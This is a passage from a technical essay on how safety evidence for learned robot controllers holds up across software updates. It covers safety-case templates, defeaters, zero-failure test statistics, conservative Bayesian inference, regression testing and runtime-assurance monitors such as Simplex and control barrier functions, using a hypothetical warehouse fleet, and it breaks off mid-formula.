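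On-board learning fits the pattern badly. Engineers compile the log of predicted errors by testing a particular model, and a detector that retrains itself overnight can start making errors that are not in the log. The team has not deployed a new model, so nothing prompts it to repeat the stage. AMLAS also focuses on models that developers train in advance on labelled examples. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the method, mainly covers traditional components such as image classifiers rather than generative models, so a vision-language-action policy is largely outside its scope.

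### SACE and the whole machine

A companion template, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers the complete machine. It starts from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then splits this into one claim about operation inside a defined context and another about operation outside it.

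For operation inside the context, developers show that they have identified the hazardous scenarios and that the design satisfies a "safe operating concept", which specifies what the machine must do to control those scenarios. For operation outside it, they show that the machine detects the boundary and follows a strategy for keeping risk low. This second argument is valuable for robots that run foundation models, because they can easily end up doing tasks that were not assessed.

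SACE's top claim covers the machine's whole life, but the activities SACE describes end before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues exclude operational safety management and the extra problems of several autonomous systems working together, and they assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists. A warehouse company could build its release claim and much of its envelope claim from SACE, but would need other guidance for updates, monitoring in service and the authority to stop. It would also have to address the risk of one faulty update reaching 500 robots at once, which an argument about a single robot does not cover.

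### The SimLingo patterns and spoken commands

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, found no existing patterns for the risks that users' instructions create, so they wrote two. Their case study is SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives a simulated car. They listed five system functions and nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, then worked out what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each.

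One pattern is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Conventional hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so Yu and colleagues extended it to also record the expected results of safe instructions. They stress that whether an instruction is safe depends on the context. In a warehouse, "put the box by the door" is harmless unless the door is a fire exit. Nine situations may be a workable start for a car, but there is no comparably short list for a robot that accepts open-ended commands.

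These patterns help with the release claim but don't cover what happens after release. The SimLingo safety case applies to a car that senses with a camera in the CARLA driving simulator. One reason it gives for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points, which measure performance in the simulator rather than harm to anyone. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous instructions and changing operating scenarios to future work. Retraining could be a particular problem for the rejection pattern, because dangerous commands are presumably rare in everyday data, so the model could easily lose its ability to refuse them.

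### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

A team could fill in all of these patterns and still produce a worthless safety case. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

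BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in the London Review of Books (*Normalisation of deviance*). Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from a hot-air duct and an in-flight refuelling modification, and that the aircraft would not have been lost. Instead, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and he found that writing the case became a box-ticking exercise.

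That assumption would be even easier to make about robots that change. A fleet that gets a new policy every four weeks will run 26 versions in two years, so at most four weeks of a two-year record without injuries come from the version now in use.

Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, thinks that the method encourages this kind of failure. The first problem her *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* lists is confirmation bias, in which people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research which found that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

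Not everyone accepts that the problem is so severe. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. This is a fair challenge to the idea that biased approval is inevitable, but he offered no data. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who all worked on SACE, reject some of the other criticisms, such as the claim that authors write safety cases only at the end of development. They still consider the risk of confirmation bias credible, which is notable because they design safety case templates.

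### Recording and answering defeaters

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for objections, or "defeaters", part of the safety case. It accepts that confirmation bias is a natural concern when a team builds a case for its own system. Outside reviewers help, but they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. The manifesto therefore requires the team to look for defeaters systematically, and to document each defeater and the answer to it as carefully as engineers document hazards.

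A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A log of a robot breaking its speed limit rebuts the envelope claim. Discovering that the speed limiter runs on the same processor as the learned policy undercuts the claim, even if no robot has ever exceeded the limit. Safety case authors can also write a countercase, a full argument that the top-level claim is false.

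Stating the opposite of a claim can reveal that evidence only appears to support the claim. Suppose that a robot completes 300 test lifts without a drop, and its developer claims a drop rate of 1 in 10,000. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing no drops is 97%. If the true rate is ten times worse, the chance is still 74%, so the test barely distinguishes the two rates. Someone who asks only whether the evidence fits the claim could miss this and accept 300 lifts as sufficient. A run of 10,000 lifts without a drop would be about 8,000 times more likely under the claimed rate than under the worse one.

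Once the authors have recorded a defeater, they have three options, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out. For the objection that testers used only dry cartons, they could:

- defeat it, by testing damp cartons and finding that the robot holds them securely
- mitigate it, by having the robot refuse damp cartons
- accept it as a residual doubt, if damp cartons are rare and light.

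If the doubt is significant and they cannot remove or reduce it, the safety case has failed.

Allowing doubts to be accepted brings back some of the old bias, because the people who write a safety case usually judge how serious its doubts are. When *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried the method on a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks, it found that there might well be significant doubt about one piece of evidence, then assumed that the doubt was minor so that the exercise could continue. The paper stated this assumption openly and made it for a demonstration, but a company could make the same assumption to meet a delivery date. Bloomfield and Rushby do not specify how strong evidence must be to count as sufficient, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports their view that no single measurement can capture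 confidence. An independent reviewer therefore still has to judge whether the accepted doubts are minor.

Adaptation can also reopen a defeater that the team has already answered. For example, if version 7 held damp cartons securely in tests, the team can close the defeater that the robot might drop them. If version 8 has a looser grip, that defeater is open again, although the log still shows it as closed. The team needs to record the version and settings that each answer relied on, so that an update reopens every answer that depended on the old policy. People could do this for each release but not for daily tuning, so during daily tuning the answers have to rest on limits that the robot cannot change, such as a minimum grip force.

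## How much test evidence survives an update

When version 8 replaces version 7 on the 500 warehouse robots, the company's test reports and record of injury-free hours are from version 7. How much they support a safety claim about version 8 depends on how similarly the two versions behave in situations where people could get hurt, and on how rare injuries have to be.

### The argument that evidence lapses

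The argument for starting again has three premises:

- A test result describes one version of a robot in one environment.
- An update produces another version.
- Retraining can change a learned policy's behaviour on any task, including tasks that the developer meant to leave alone.

If all three hold, results from version 7 don't automatically apply to version 8, and someone has to argue that they do.

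Reliability statisticians accept, almost by definition, the premise that test results apply only to the system tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* holds that testing supports a reliability claim only if the testers used the same version of the software. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out that their statistical model is certain to hold only if neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Taken literally, though, the premise would rule out most testing. No two robots have identically worn grippers, so results from ten test robots could never apply to the other 490. Assessors always have to decide which differences matter. The premise is more reasonable as a default, with assessors assuming that a new policy matters until someone shows that it doesn't.

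Deciding what counts as "another version" also takes judgement. If an update changes only the screen that shows staff the battery levels, the company can confirm that the policy files are identical and keep its evidence about grip. It would still need to check that the update hasn't slowed the robot's computer.

Learned policies differ most from ordinary software on the premise about retraining. An engineer who changes one module of a conventional program can often show that the change can't affect another. A policy's weights aren't divided by task in this way, which is also why retraining can erase old skills. Some designs confine the change. Physical Intelligence's method freezes the large model and trains two small networks beside it, so the large model's proposed movements stay the same. But the robot carries out an edited version of those movements, so tests of the unedited proposals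 no longer show what it does.

In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, a conceptual paper from Panasonic with no experimental data, Ando treats fleet updates that invalidate an old safety case as a problem particular to physical AI. Ando also observes that the usual robot-learning benchmarks don't systematically test whether a robot can be updated without getting worse.

### The objection that most updates are small

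A developer could reply that most updates are small, and that it is wasteful to discard a year of records because the robots now grip slightly differently. This is partly right, but it matters what is small. Suppose that version 8 behaves exactly like version 7 in 9,999 working hours out of 10,000. In the remaining hour, perhaps when somebody reaches under a raised box, it has a 1 in 100 chance of injuring that person. The update has then added

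1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 injury per million hours.

If the safety case allows a total of one injury per million robot-hours, this update has used up that allowance with almost no visible change. A small change in the weights or in average behaviour is therefore weak evidence that risk has changed only slightly.

The developer could also point to its record, since a long series of harmless updates is a reason to trust the next one. But the record has to be long. If one update in five were harmful, the developer would still have about a 5% chance of getting through a year's 13 updates without a harmful one, so a clean first year excludes that rate with only about 95% confidence. The record also counts only if the developer would have noticed the harm, which is doubtful when each version runs for four weeks.

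These replies do refute the extreme view that an update makes old evidence worthless. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise current practice for treating old evidence as all or nothing. Reusing all of it risks overconfidence, and discarding all of it wastes information that was expensive to collect. To do better than either, an assessor needs to know how much evidence the claim required in the first place.

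### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a robot causes injuries at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that one injury makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability of getting through T hours without an injury is then

P(no injuries in T hours) = e^(−λT).

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit p, a tester needs enough hours that a robot with rate p would get through them without injury at most 5% of the time:

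e^(−pT) ≤ 0.05, which gives T ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

For a limit of 1 injury in 1 million hours, the tester needs 3 million injury-free hours. The 500 robots together work 8,000 hours a day, so this takes 375 days. If the company replaces the policy every four weeks, each version accumulates only 224,000 hours. Even without injuries, those hours can support only a rate of 3/224,000, or about 1.3 injuries in 100,000 hours, which is about 13 times the limit. To collect 3 million hours in four weeks, the company would need about 6,700 robots.

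The rule is also difficult to meet for robots that are within the limit. A robot with half the permitted injury rate has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without an injury. For a 90% chance, its rate must be about 1/28 of the limit. If one injury occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 593 days with this fleet.

Evidence about frequent failures is much easier to rebuild after an update. To show that robots drop fewer than one box in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 lifts without a drop, which the fleet can complete in two hours at 30 lifts per robot per hour. Workers are exposed to the new policy during that time, and the company still can't rebuild its evidence about serious injuries before version 9 arrives.

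### Independence and a constant environment

Both assumptions behind the rule are doubtful for a robot fleet. All 500 robots run the same policy, so they share its weaknesses. If a supplier switches to glossy packaging that the cameras misread, robots in every warehouse may start failing in the same week. An assessor also learns less from a thousand robot-hours in one aisle on one afternoon than from a thousand hours spread over different sites and seasons.

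Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare. They are stricter about the environment, requiring the record to cover the same variety of situations, in the same proportions, as the robot will meet in its work. Summer driving doesn't represent winter driving, and a single test vehicle can't visit every region in which a future fleet will operate. An assessor can also include doubt about independence in the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) belongs to a line of research that estimates how much a reliability claim weakens if test outcomes influence one another.

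A single average failure rate can also hide a dangerous situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that one overall failure probability rarely suits learned components, because their performance depends so much on context. Their method divides the operating domain into situations, such as rain with high wind at night, and keeps a separate record of evidence for each. When they tried it on an image detector trained on road scenes, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that a pooled rate had hidden.

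Separate records are more accurate, but each contains less evidence. Three conditions with two values each, such as dry or damp boxes, produce eight situations. If these were equally common, four weeks of fleet operation would provide 28,000 hours in each, enough to support a rate of only about 1 in 9,300 hours. Real situations are usually not equally common, so the rare ones would have far fewer hours.

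The rule also assumes that the records are accurate. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record the number of failures but not their type. For a monitor that decides whether to stop a vehicle, a needless stop and a missed danger are both failures, but they have very different consequences. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously. A warehouse company that hopes to reuse version 7's record would therefore have to log the version, the conditions and the type of each failure from the start, because it can't reliably add those details two years later.

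### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

The best-known use of the zero-failure rule is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

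Kalra and Paddock were writing before Waymo or anyone else had run a large driverless service, so 275 million miles is less daunting today. But their calculation still applies to only one version of the software at a time. If the developer changes the software every month of those twelve and a half years, the total is spread across about 150 versions, none of which has driven close to that distance.

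The problem predates automated cars. In the 1990s, regulators wanted catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and several researchers showed that no affordable amount of testing could establish this for software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues call such requirements "ultra-high reliability". According to Bishop and colleagues, Western civil aviation regulators therefore accept evidence of good engineering practice instead of asking for statistical proof about design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for good practice and independent checks, including statistical tests, though usually for systems with less extreme targets.

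### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure rule does not take into account what the assessor knew before the test. Its 95% confidence means that a robot with a failure rate at the limit would pass only 5% of the time, not that the tested robot is 95% likely to be safe enough. To get the probability that a robot is safe enough, an assessor needs Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives.

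A full prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one in that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this rate is below 1 in 100 million hours". The method then finds the least favourable result among all the priors that fit those beliefs.

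Suppose that the assessor has prior confidence θ that the injury rate is no higher than ε, a value well below the limit p. The worst case puts the good possibilities exactly at ε and the bad ones barely above p, where they are hardest to expose. After T hours without an injury, the confidence that the rate meets the limit is at least

θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)].

If we are already 90% confident (θ) that the injury rate is no higher than 1 in 100 million per hour (ε), the fleet needs about 755,000 injury-free hours to reach 95% confidence that it meets the target of 1 in 1 million (p). That takes 94 days instead of 375. Bishop and colleagues, citing earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, report that the same reasoning cuts the 275 million miles to 69 million for someone already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target.

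The saving comes from the prior belief and disappears if that belief is weak. With 50% prior confidence, the warehouse fleet needs almost 3 million hours again. Even with 90%, four weeks without an injury raises the confidence only to about 92%. Bishop and colleagues advise care with priors, citing two expensive systems that had been extensively checked. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. The Ariane case is especially relevant to updates because the software that failed had worked on Ariane 4, which flew a different path.

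Bishop and colleagues also ask how much longer a system can operate before the risk of a mishap becomes too high, which is a more modest question than whether it is safe for life. An assessor who begins with 92% confidence that a system has no dangerous design fault can, after some period without a mishap, be 95% confident that a further period five times as long will also be free of mishaps. For a constant fleet of 500 robots, 28 days without a mishap would justify another 140. If the fleet is growing steadily from nothing, future operation accumulates faster than past operation did, so the factor in calendar time falls from 5 to √6 − 1, or about 1.45.

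This method suits a cautious launch, but it has conditions that the warehouse robots don't meet. A belief in zero dangerous faults may be plausible for a simple safety monitor, but hardly for a large learned policy. One mishap also destroys the confidence completely. Bishop and colleagues expect the method to work best for machines that do well-understood jobs in factories and mines, where engineers traditionally avoid changing anything critical. The warehouse robots work in that kind of environment, but their developer updates them more like consumer cars, and version 7's 140-day horizon is of little use if the company replaces it on day 28.

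### Carrying confidence across an update

For old evidence to count towards a new version, the assessor needs some confidence that the new version is no worse. Several industries already argue this way. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) mentions two phrases used in certifying critical systems, "proven in use" and "globally at least equivalent". French railway law requires the second. These rules seldom specify how much confidence an equivalence claim deserves, or how to combine it with new tests.

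Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that version 7 meets the injury limit and 90% confident that version 8 is no worse. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15% in the worst case, when they don't overlap, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that version 8 meets the limit. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) obtain this lower bound as one step in a longer derivation in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Both percentages have to be degrees of belief, so the assessor can't use the 95% from the zero-failure rule in this sum without first combining it with a prior.

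The bound falls quickly if each version relies on the one before it and nobody adds new evidence.

| Updates since version 7 | Guaranteed confidence, at 90% per update | Confidence if the doubts are independent, at 90% per update | Guaranteed confidence, at 99% per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 85% | 86% | 94% |
| 4 | 55% | 62% | 91% |
| 9 | 5% | 37% | 86% |
| 13 | 0% | 24% | 82% |

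After four updates, or 16 weeks, the guaranteed figure is 55%. It is this low because the old record, plus four moderately convincing claims of "no worse", no longer guarantees much. The drop doesn't mean that the robots have become more dangerous. The company can avoid most of the loss by comparing version 11 directly with version 7. If it can be 90% confident in that single comparison, the guaranteed figure returns to 85%, whatever happened in between.

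Testing the new version also helps, up to a point. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor is 99% confident that an old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that its replacement is no worse. Before any tests of the replacement, the worst-case expected failure probability is 11%, because the method assumes that a worse replacement might fail every time. After 10 successful demands this falls to 0.5%, and after 1,000 to about 0.1%. More tests can't bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor has expressed no confidence that the old system is better than that. Inherited evidence can therefore quickly restore roughly the old claim for a new version, but it doesn't support a stronger one.

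Their most surprising result is that using the belief about the old system's failure rate unchanged as the prior for the new one can be optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. If version 7 had an even chance of being perfect or of dropping 1 box in 10, then 50 lifts without a drop nearly exclude the bad possibility, and the expected drop rate is about 0.05%. If version 8 is better, so that its bad possibility is 1 drop in 100, 50 clean lifts would probably miss the fault, and the expected rate afterwards is about 0.4%, seven times higher.

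A change of environment raises the same problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city, with its software unchanged. In their example, difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which they take as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. On these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. This ratio of roughly eight to one is a useful corrective to counting all of the old evidence or none of it, but it comes from one set of assumed numbers. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises confidence from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little. They leave software updates to future work, so their results don't support using the ratio for a retrained policy.

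All these methods need a number for "no worse", and that number is hard to defend for a learned policy. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* mentions reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate of earlier versions. But Bishop and colleagues warn that attempts to repair a learned system may not reduce its failures, and could make the failure rate go up and down without a clear trend.

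### Simulation as evidence

Simulation can supply the test hours that don't fit in a four-week release cycle. A thousand simulated robots running day and night would complete 3 million hours in 125 days, and ten thousand would need less than two weeks. Another option is a learned world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's action. The policy can train inside these predictions, and the model may be even cheaper to set up than a simulation.

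The evidence is then only as good as the simulator. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a simulator reproduces the failures that matter. If it doesn't, a clean run is no evidence that the robot is safe, so even a billion simulated hours guarantee no more than 80% confidence. In an example about automated cars, Bishop and colleagues also settle on 80% confidence before road tests begin, partly because the simulations may be unrealistic. Once a developer can easily run many simulated hours, checking the simulator against real robots is more useful than running it for longer.

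Developers often check a simulator by correlating simulated and real success rates across several policies. A high correlation shows that the simulator ranks policies well, which helps in choosing between versions, but not that its predicted rates are right. If five versions succeed on 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of simulated attempts, and on 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of real ones, the correlation is a perfect 1.0 although the simulator overestimates every success rate by 20 percentage points. Success rates in this range are also very weak evidence about an injury that should happen once in a million hours. A simulator can predict ordinary performance closely and still omit real conditions such as damp cardboard.

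Engineers can replay recordings of version 7's work to version 8, but they can compare the two versions' commands only until version 8 chooses a different movement. After that, the cameras would have recorded something else, and engineers need a model to predict what. Salako and Muhammad describe this problem for safety monitors. If a monitor brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to estimate what would have happened without braking, including how other people would have reacted, and the answer depends on their model.

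Shadow mode avoids some of this. Version 8 runs on the working robots and computes commands, while version 7 still moves the arms. Over four weeks, the company would get 224,000 hours of comparison with real boxes and lighting, at no added risk to workers. This is a good test of whether an update is small, because every disagreement between the versions marks where the old evidence may not apply. However, shadow mode can't show what would have happened if version 8 had moved the arms.

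### What regression tests can show

A regression test checks whether a new version can still do something that an earlier version did successfully. The company might keep a suite of tests that includes every past incident, such as the damp carton that slipped in March and the worker who reached under a raised box. Ando proposes regression-test coverage as one measure of whether a robot is ready for updates. Ando would test whether a new model, map or set of skills preserves safety and timing as well as competence.

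Such tests are good at proving that an update has made something worse. If version 7 handled a scenario reliably and version 8 repeatedly fails it, the claim that the update is "no worse" is false for that scenario, and the company learns this before any worker encounters the failure. The tests are especially useful for rarely used skills, whose loss an average score can hide, as long as the test list includes those skills.

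A pass is weaker evidence because a small test can miss a real decline. If an update lowers a robot's success rate on a difficult grasp from 95% to 90%, twenty attempts would usually miss the change. Testers would need about 430 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. Ten robots in a test hall could make 30,000 lifts in about six days, enough to check a limit of one dropped box in 10,000 within the release cycle. To check the injury limit, the same robots would need more than 50 years at 16 hours a day.

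The suite also becomes less informative as developers train on it. If they train version 9 on the scenarios that version 8 failed, a later pass shows that the robot has learned those scenarios, but is weaker evidence that it can handle similar ones. The company can limit this by keeping some scenarios from the training team and by varying the boxes, the lighting and the people's movements between test runs. But a new version may still fail in situations where the old one never did.

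If version 8 fails its tests or does badly in service, the company can put version 7 back. Ando counts successful rollback as evidence in its own right. Version 7's record also applies again, as long as the warehouses and the robots' hardware haven't changed much since. The company should rehearse the rollback, because if it fails on 40 robots, the fleet will be running two policies.

Regression tests and a few hours of supervised work can replace most of the evidence that an update invalidates about dropped boxes, but not about serious injuries. For those, 90% confidence that the risk is no worse has to come mainly from features the update did not change, such as a speed limit enforced by separate hardware. If the only support for that 90% is that version 8 passed the same tests as version 7, the assessor should use a lower number.

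## Limiting what a learned controller can do

A speed limit enforced by separate hardware is a simple form of runtime assurance, a design in which a trusted monitor overrides an untrusted controller before the machine leaves its safety envelope. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup controller it switches to, and can leave the learned policy unverified. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, say that engineers need not repeat this verification when the untrusted controller changes. If so, version 7's evidence about collisions would still apply to version 8 of the warehouse policy, without any new test hours. But the update must also not change anything the monitor relies on, such as how hard the robot can brake.

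### Taking over while a safe outcome is still reachable

On a warehouse robot, runtime assurance would repeat the same cycle many times a second:

1. The learned policy proposes an action, such as driving forward at 1.5 metres a second.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the robot would reach, and checks whether the fallback controller, a simple verified program that brakes to a halt, could still prevent a collision from there.
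3. If it could, the monitor passes the action to the motors unchanged.
4. If it could not, the monitor blocks the action and the fallback controller takes over.
5. The policy gets control back when a set condition holds, such as a clear path or a reset by a member of staff.

The monitor has to look ahead because a collision can become unavoidable before the robot touches anyone. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't brake in time. The safety envelope must therefore contain only states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

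Engineers can calculate the boundary of the envelope in advance, which leaves little work for the robot's computer but becomes intractable for complicated machines. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre in each cycle. This suits adaptive robots better, because after a change of load the engineers only have to update a number in the simulation. However, the predictions are less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

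In May 2016, an automatic collision avoidance system saved an F-16 after its student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before the system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller in this case was a person, but engineers have since applied the same principle to learned controllers on the X-62A research jet.

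The F-16 system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, which helped win pilots' acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Similarly, an overcautious monitor in a warehouse could end up protecting nobody, because staff would look for a way to bypass the scanner if the robots stopped ten times a shift for loose plastic sheeting.

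### Simplex and ASTM F3269

The classic design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches between a complex controller and a simple one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They run the fast one, prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items, and check that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, they use the slow program, so the result is always correctly sorted.

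Motor commands are harder to check than sorted lists, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex checks only whether the machine would still be in a state that the simple controller can handle. The monitor rejects any command that might take the machine outside that region and allows all others. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should stay within the stability limits of a simpler controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

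Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify:

- faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches to it
- the simple controller runs on time
- it works correctly despite every fault that the designers have assumed could occur.

A learned policy that shares a processor with the monitor can slow the monitor down. If version 8 of the policy is a larger model and takes computing time that the monitor needs, the robot's reaction time might rise from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, even though the monitor's code hasn't changed. At 1.5 metres a second, the robot would travel another 15 centimetres before braking.

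In the traditional design, the simple controller keeps control permanently after it takes over (Phan, 2019). Phan's Neural Simplex Architecture can correct the learned controller after a takeover and return control to it. This keeps the robot in use, but the corrected controller is a new version, so the safety case needs new evidence about everything the monitor doesn't guard.

ASTM F3269 is an aviation standard for using runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of systems that contain complex functions. The first edition, published in 2017, was for unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more broadly. A robot maker can borrow the method, but would still have to show that its own fallback is safe around people on a warehouse floor.

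### A heavier load and a longer stop

The simplest case is a robot driving towards a person who is standing still. If it moves at speed v, takes τ seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a, it needs

stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2a).

The robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so it travels 0.3 metres before braking and 0.375 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore intervene while the person is still at least 0.675 metres away.

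Now suppose the robot learns to carry two boxes at once, and the heavier load cuts its braking to 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.863 metres to stop. A monitor that still uses the old figure will trigger the stop about 19 centimetres too late, and the robot will hit the person at about 0.87 metres a second, more than half its original speed. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the required distance rises from 1.80 to 2.38 metres, and the shortfall grows to 59 centimetres.

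The policy stayed within its speed limit and the monitor worked as designed, but the envelope failed because it assumed a braking rate that the robot's own learning had changed. The proof still holds for a robot that brakes at 3 metres per second squared, but the robot in the aisle no longer does. This is an important limit on the claim that verification survives a change of controller. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system departs from it significantly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* includes insufficient braking and out-of-date position estimates among the faults that can undermine an otherwise acceptable action.

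The company could assume the weaker braking for every load, but the robot would then have to slow to 1.29 metres a second to stop within the original 0.675 metres. The company could instead weigh each load and refuse any heavier than the assessors tested. It could also measure the braking at every ordinary stop and lower the speed limit when the braking weakens. Measurement would also detect weaker braking from causes that nobody predicted, such as worn brakes or a dusty floor, provided that the problem appears in an ordinary stop before an emergency one.

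### Control barrier functions

Switching abruptly to the fallback controller has practical costs. Near the boundary, the robot may flip rapidly between the policy and full braking, which wears out its parts. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. It is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the robot above, h can be the spare distance:

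h = distance to the person − stopping distance.

In each cycle, a filter considers the accelerations that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

and picks the one closest to what the policy proposed. The designers choose α, a positive number. While h is large, the condition lets it shrink quickly, but the permitted rate falls to zero as h does. The spare distance after t seconds is therefore at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), so a robot that starts safe never reaches a negative h.

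For a robot at 1.5 metres a second, with the original braking and α set to 2 per second, the condition becomes

acceleration ≤ (2h − 1.5)/0.7.

The table shows what happens if the policy proposes to speed up at 0.5 metres per second squared.

| Distance to the person | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.000 m | 1.325 m | 1.64 m/s² | Passes the proposal unchanged |
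| 1.425 m | 0.750 m | 0 | Holds the speed constant |
| 1.000 m | 0.325 m | −1.21 m/s² | Brakes gently |
| 0.675 m | 0 | −2.14 m/s² | Brakes hard |

With α set to 1, the filter would already prevent any increase in speed at 2.175 metres, so a smaller α makes it intervene earlier and more gently.

In the last row, the filter requires braking of 2.14 metres per second squared, but the robot with the heavier load can manage only 2, so no available command meets the condition. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study this conflict between a filter's safety condition and what the motors and brakes can do. For systems with linear equations of motion, they derive tests that certify in advance a region where the filter has a solution. A developer could repeat such a test for each new load, if a linear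 model describes the robot well enough. Designers also have to decide what the robot does when the filter has no solution.

### Testing a learned barrier while the robot works

A formula for spare distance is easy to write for a robot driving in a straight line. For an arm that handles bottles and drawers, researchers may instead train a neural network as the barrier. The network can be wrong from the start, or become wrong when the robot or its surroundings change. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test such a barrier against what the robot does.

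High values of their barrier, B, indicate danger, whereas high values of h indicate safety. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one time step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most B's starting value. The third condition is the vulnerable one because it depends on how the real system moves.

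The monitor tests that condition by betting against it. It begins each run with a score of 1, and updates the score at every step:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × change in B).

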